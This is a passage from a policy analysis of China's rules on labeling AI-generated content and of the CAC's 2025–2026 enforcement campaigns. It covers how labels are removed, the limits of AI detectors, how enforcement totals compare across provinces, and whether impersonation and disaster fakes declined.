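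The seller then had to declare the video as AI-generated when uploading it, but a seller who wants fans to believe the athlete is real has a strong incentive not to. Even without that declaration, the platform should have found the record and displayed a notice beside the video. This second notice is important because viewers can easily miss one that appears for two seconds in the corner of the screen.

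The seller could easily remove both labels. Trimming the first two seconds removes a notice that appears only there, and recording the screen or exporting the video from editing software can produce a copy without the record. The platform then has to detect the AI content itself. If it does, it adds a notice that it suspects AI; otherwise, someone has to complain. An executive at Tencent told People's Daily Online that the company adds a floating label once it has verified a complaint. That label helps later viewers, but not those who have already bought the eggs. Douyin has built a database of famous people's likenesses to catch impersonators earlier.

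A label would not have made the video lawful either, though labels help buyers avoid being fooled. China's Civil Code protects a person's likeness and voice, and the seller never obtained the athlete's consent, so the athlete could object even if the fake were correctly labeled.

### Do the labels appear, and do they last?

The largest published numbers come from Xinhua. Four months after the rules took effect, AI services including Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and leading social media platforms had put notices on more than 220 million items. The rules clearly changed what companies do, but calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of items that should have been labeled. Most of the 150 billion may be chatbot answers that nobody posted.

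Xinhua also cites a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which found that users' scepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40 percent. Xinhua doesn't describe the sample or method behind that figure. The team also said that the time needed to trace responsibility fell from 72 hours to 12 in a cross-border investigation of AI-made fake news. This is plausible, because the metadata is meant to make tracing easier, but it is the result of a single investigation.

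A better test would be to upload files of known origin and count how many get a label. Indicator, a publication that studies online deception, reported in 2025 that platforms outside China were failing to label AI content as they had promised. Its March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, tested more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI by posting them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The results were inconsistent, although LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). These platforms had mostly promised to label AI content voluntarily, so the findings can't be applied to China. They do show that a platform can fail to label a lot of AI content even when users make little effort to hide its origin.

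For China itself, OCPL offers observations rather than counts. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabeled AI videos on Xiaohongshu in February 2026, and OCPL found many more there and on WeChat in early June. Two people's browsing can't establish how common such videos are, but it can show that obvious cases still get through nine months after the rules took effect. Regulators evidently saw room for improvement too, since in March 2026 they had 12 major platforms test and improve their labeling tools (Yicai Global, 2026).

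Removing AI labels can be cheap. Xinhua's reporters searched shopping and social media sites for "AI mark removal" and found basic tools for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services costing thousands of yuan. The more careful sellers clean the metadata, convert the file several times and repost it across platforms. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing center in Gansu, told Xinhua that changing the format can be enough to get content past a second platform, because platforms differ in their standards and ability to detect AI.

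Automatic detection can't fully make up for lost metadata. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but only 55% when AI had altered part of a real photograph. Other detectors, trained on one model's images, lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models, and compression reduced accuracy further. Partly altered images are probably the more worrying case, because an impersonator can swap a face into otherwise genuine footage.

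Platforms can respond by flagging more content, but then they also mislabel more human work. Xiaohongshu and Weibo users complain that their own writing gets an AI notice when it follows a popular template. Digital artists also find their work labeled "may contain AI", and some now livestream themselves drawing to prove that the work is theirs.

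## What did enforcement produce, and did the abuses decline?

The CAC's published totals cover what regulators and platforms acted on, not how much abuse there was. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the abuse before or after the campaign, so the evidence on whether it declined is indirect and comes mostly from later enforcement.

### The first-phase totals

On 20 June 2025, about seven weeks after the launch, the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and more than 3,700 accounts, and removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or rule-breaking information. The products included apps, AI agents and mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one.

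English reports differ on what happened to the accounts. CGTN and Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) both say they were "shut down", while Jiang says "handled", which is closer to the Chinese. CAICT's *互联网法治研究报告(2025 年)* (2025) uses *chuzhi* (处置), "to deal with", which can cover anything from a warning or a temporary ban on posting to permanent closure. The report uses the same verb for the products, so some of the 3,500 may have stayed online after their developers fixed them.

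The announcement also described local work. Beijing opened a channel for reporting AI abuse and handled 26 reports, a tiny number for a city of more than 20 million people. The social media platform Weibo dealt with over 4,800 pieces of content while removing tutorials and goods connected with illegal AI products. According to Digital Policy Alert, Jiangsu province screened and blocked risky AI-related domains, Tianjin set up monitoring of model security, and Xiaohongshu fine-tuned its models to reduce risks. Work like Tianjin's could matter more than deleting a few thousand posts, but the totals don't include it.

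### Do the figures add up?

By 12 June, eight days before the national results came out, Shanghai had reported removing more than 820,000 posts, penalizing more than 1,400 accounts and taking down about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode. Shanghai accounted for most of the national totals if they include these figures.

Much the same happened in 2026, when the CAC ran its larger campaign. Xinhua reported the national first-phase results on 6 July, and MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) gives Shanghai's results for 13 May to 26 June. The table compares the two sets of figures, which the authorities published as rounded minimums.

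| | National, 2025 | Shanghai, 2025 | Shanghai's share | National, 2026 | Shanghai, 2026 | Shanghai's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products (agents only for Shanghai) | 3,500 | 2,700 | 77% | 14,000 | 14,000 | about 100% |
| Items | 960,000 | 820,000 | 85% | 6 million | 4.87 million | 81% |
| Accounts | 3,700 | 1,400 | 38% | 26,000 | 18,000 | 69% |

Part of the explanation is probably where companies are based. Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD answer to the Shanghai office, so a post they delete can count toward Shanghai's total wherever its author lives.

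The product figures are harder to accept. In 2026 Shanghai's count of agents alone roughly equals the national count of websites, apps and agents together. Either the national total leaves out some of Shanghai's agents, or other provinces contributed very little to it, even though the same national announcement says Beijing took down a batch of AI apps.

The product totals are also hard to interpret because a single agent counts as one product, and so does an app with millions of users. A case from August or September 2026 involved several agents on the same platforms, each with a cover picture and a profile, that had pornographic material in their descriptions and conversations. Removing such agents from one platform that lets people create their own chatbot characters could add thousands of products to the total.

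Jiang reports that platforms in Zhejiang intercepted or cleared more than 25.5 million pieces of information and queries. That is about 27 times the national figure for items, so it can't be part of the national total. Most of the gap probably comes from counting queries. When a chatbot refuses a request for a fake nude, the platform has blocked a query, but there is no post to remove. One person trying twenty wordings could add twenty to the count.

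Shanghai also seems to have counted blocked and cleared items together. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to a delegate of the city's legislature, describes the 820,000 items as "blocked and cleared" by 15 platforms. The national total may therefore include blocked material from Shanghai but leave out nearly all of Zhejiang's. Without a common definition, it makes little sense to rank provinces by these numbers or to treat their sum as exact.

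### The missing second-phase total

The second phase covered most of what the public would recognize as AI abuse. Searches in Chinese and English turned up no national total for that phase, though the CAC may have published one.

Two later official documents also give no results for the second phase. CAICT's December 2025 review of the year describes what that phase targeted but reports results only for the first. Shanghai's April 2026 reply presents the city's results for the 2025 campaign, but its three figures are the same ones the city had reported by 12 June. Either Shanghai stopped counting before the second phase, or the officials who wrote the reply reused the old numbers.

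The end of the second phase is also hard to isolate because it overlapped with another campaign. On 24 July 2025, about a week before the AI campaign was due to finish, the CAC began a two-month drive against false information from "self-media", meaning accounts run by individuals or small outfits rather than established news organizations. Red Hot Cyber's *China cracks down on fake news generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) presents the drive as a campaign against AI fakes. CAICT describes it more broadly, as covering malicious hype, distorted facts, unreliable professional advice, and unlabeled material that people could mistake for real events. A platform that deleted a fake flood video on 26 July could have reported the deletion under either campaign, or both.

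The CAC published totals for both phases of the 2026 campaign, but because of this gap, only the first can be compared with a 2025 figure.

### Who was punished?

Deleting a post is a light penalty, especially if its author can make another in a minute. Fines, confiscated profits and closed services are more likely to deter people, but they appear much less often in the published record.

During the first phase, Shanghai penalized three services that had failed to meet registration requirements. Other cases came soon after the campaign:

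- In September 2025, the CAC published ten enforcement cases on network security, personal data and AI. One concerned a technology company in Zhejiang and the safety assessment required for deep synthesis services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*.
- The same month, Douyin banned more than 1,000 accounts that used AI to impersonate Yu Donglai, the founder of a popular supermarket chain. Authorities in Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan (about $21,000) and confiscated its illegal gains, according to OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025).
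- Beijing's market regulator handled its first case of AI-forged celebrities in false advertising, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports.
- In November, the CAC issued warnings, ordered corrections and had apps removed from stores for breaking the new labeling rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

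The Beijing case came from a different regulator, so the CAC's totals probably exclude it and to that extent understate enforcement. Penalties for labeling failures later extended to individuals. In April 2026, the CAC penalized three apps and also the people responsible, China Daily (2026) reported.

Formal penalties are still rare compared with removals. In 2025, the CAC's local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for regulatory talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). These figures cover everything the CAC regulates, including data security and privacy, so AI can account for only some of the fines.

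### Did the same abuses come back?

The abuses continued. Impersonation allows the closest comparison over time because the CAC announced results on AI imitations of public figures in both November 2025 and November 2026.

The 2025 action targeted accounts that imitated public figures in livestreams and short videos to sell things. The CAC said the accounts were "seriously undermining the online ecosystem", Jiang (2025) reported in *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*. Platforms removed over 8,700 items and dealt with more than 11,000 accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration removed over 8’700 illegal items*. A year later the figures were more than 47,000 items and 3,961 accounts, Xinhua reported.

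The number of items rose more than fivefold while the number of accounts fell by almost two-thirds, more likely because the two actions worked differently than because impersonation became more or less common. Platforms removed less than one item per account in 2025 and about twelve in 2026. The 2025 ratio suggests that they closed many accounts for posing as somebody rather than for particular posts. The second action also covered more than selling, including a false rumor that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease and fake celebrities who told emotional stories in the first person to gain followers.

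Some of the 2026 sellers used photographs of celebrities' relatives, or altered images of the celebrities themselves. This may be a way around the databases of famous faces that platforms had been building, which won't necessarily recognize relatives.

The number of accounts penalized for unlabeled content rose sharply. In February 2026, regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode (2026). By early May, the number of accounts had passed 98,000, according to OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). The May figure may include the February accounts, but even then most of the penalties came in less than three months.

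Disaster rumors, which the 2025 campaign had singled out, persisted too. In July 2026, during the next campaign, Chinese authorities detained four people and penalized 23 others for making or spreading AI fakes about floods. OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026) reports that the fakes caused panic and disrupted emergency work in several provinces. These cases show that the threat of punishment didn't stop everyone, but not whether such fakes had become more or less common.

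### Why were the 2026 totals so much higher?

In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, the CAC dealt with four times as many AI products, about six times as many items and seven times as many accounts as in 2025. It also had 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets taken down. The 2026 results came 67 days after the launch, compared with 51 days in 2025, but the number of items per day still rose almost fivefold.

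In the second phase, according to Xinhua, regulators and platforms cleared more than 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. They dealt with almost twice as many accounts as in the first phase, as one would expect because the second phase targeted the people who post.

More abuse could explain part of the rise since 2025. China Daily reported that people in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. If output kept growing at anything like that rate, the number of abusive clips could have grown several times over while their share of all clips fell. A smaller share would be little comfort to victims, but it would mean that the rules were having some effect.

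Platforms also got better at finding violations. During the 2026 campaign, Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and others expanded their databases of faces, voiceprints and known violations, and improved models that examine text, pictures and sound together. Huawei's app store began checking whether AI apps had completed their filing and labeling. The kind of fake that went unnoticed in 2025 might therefore have been counted in 2026.

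The 2026 campaign was also wider in scope and ran a month longer. Xinhua lists new targets such as "digital swill", meaning muddled, low-grade AI material. The campaign's first phase added "data poisoning", the planting of false or harmful material in the data that AI systems use. In 2026, platforms removed some posts that they would probably have left alone a year earlier.

Officials also put in more effort, and the CAC opened a special section for public complaints about AI. In Shanghai, at least, they probably didn't just inspect more companies. The city directed 17 platforms in 2026, up from 15 in 2025, but the number of items rose almost sixfold. Most of the increase must have come from what happened on each platform, or from how the platforms counted items.

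A little arithmetic shows what the totals would have to mean for abuse to have fallen:

removals = abusive items × share that platforms find and remove

Removals per day rose about 4.8-fold. If the rules and the method of counting had stayed the same, abuse would have fallen only if the share that platforms caught had risen by a larger factor. For example, if they caught 10% in 2025, they would have needed to catch more than 48% in 2026. If they already caught more than about 21% in 2025, abuse couldn't have fallen, because the share can't exceed 100%. The required rise in detection is actually smaller, since the scope widened and some of the extra removals were of things that didn't count before. But a decline would still require a very large improvement in detection, a very large change in what counted, or a combination of the two.

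### The official claim of a decline

The Shanghai reply claims that the 2025 campaign "significantly reduced" rule-breaking AI information, but the only evidence it gives is the number of removals. It doesn't estimate how much of this information there was at the start or how much remained.

According to the same document, AI detection is still expensive and not accurate enough. The delegate had asked about buyers who use AI to fake pictures of damaged goods and then demand compensation from the shop. The campaign's list of thirteen problems didn't mention this fraud specifically. Shanghai's cyberspace office now plans to have platforms remove tutorials for it, which will presumably raise the next removal total again.

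A better test would be for each large platform to have people check a random sample of new videos every month, always using the same definition. Platforms could start with impersonation, because it is easier to define than "harmful" content and the person being imitated can often confirm that a video is fake. The checkers would still miss some convincing fakes. But if the share of impersonations in the sample fell while the platforms were removing more of them, that would be some evidence that enforcement was working.
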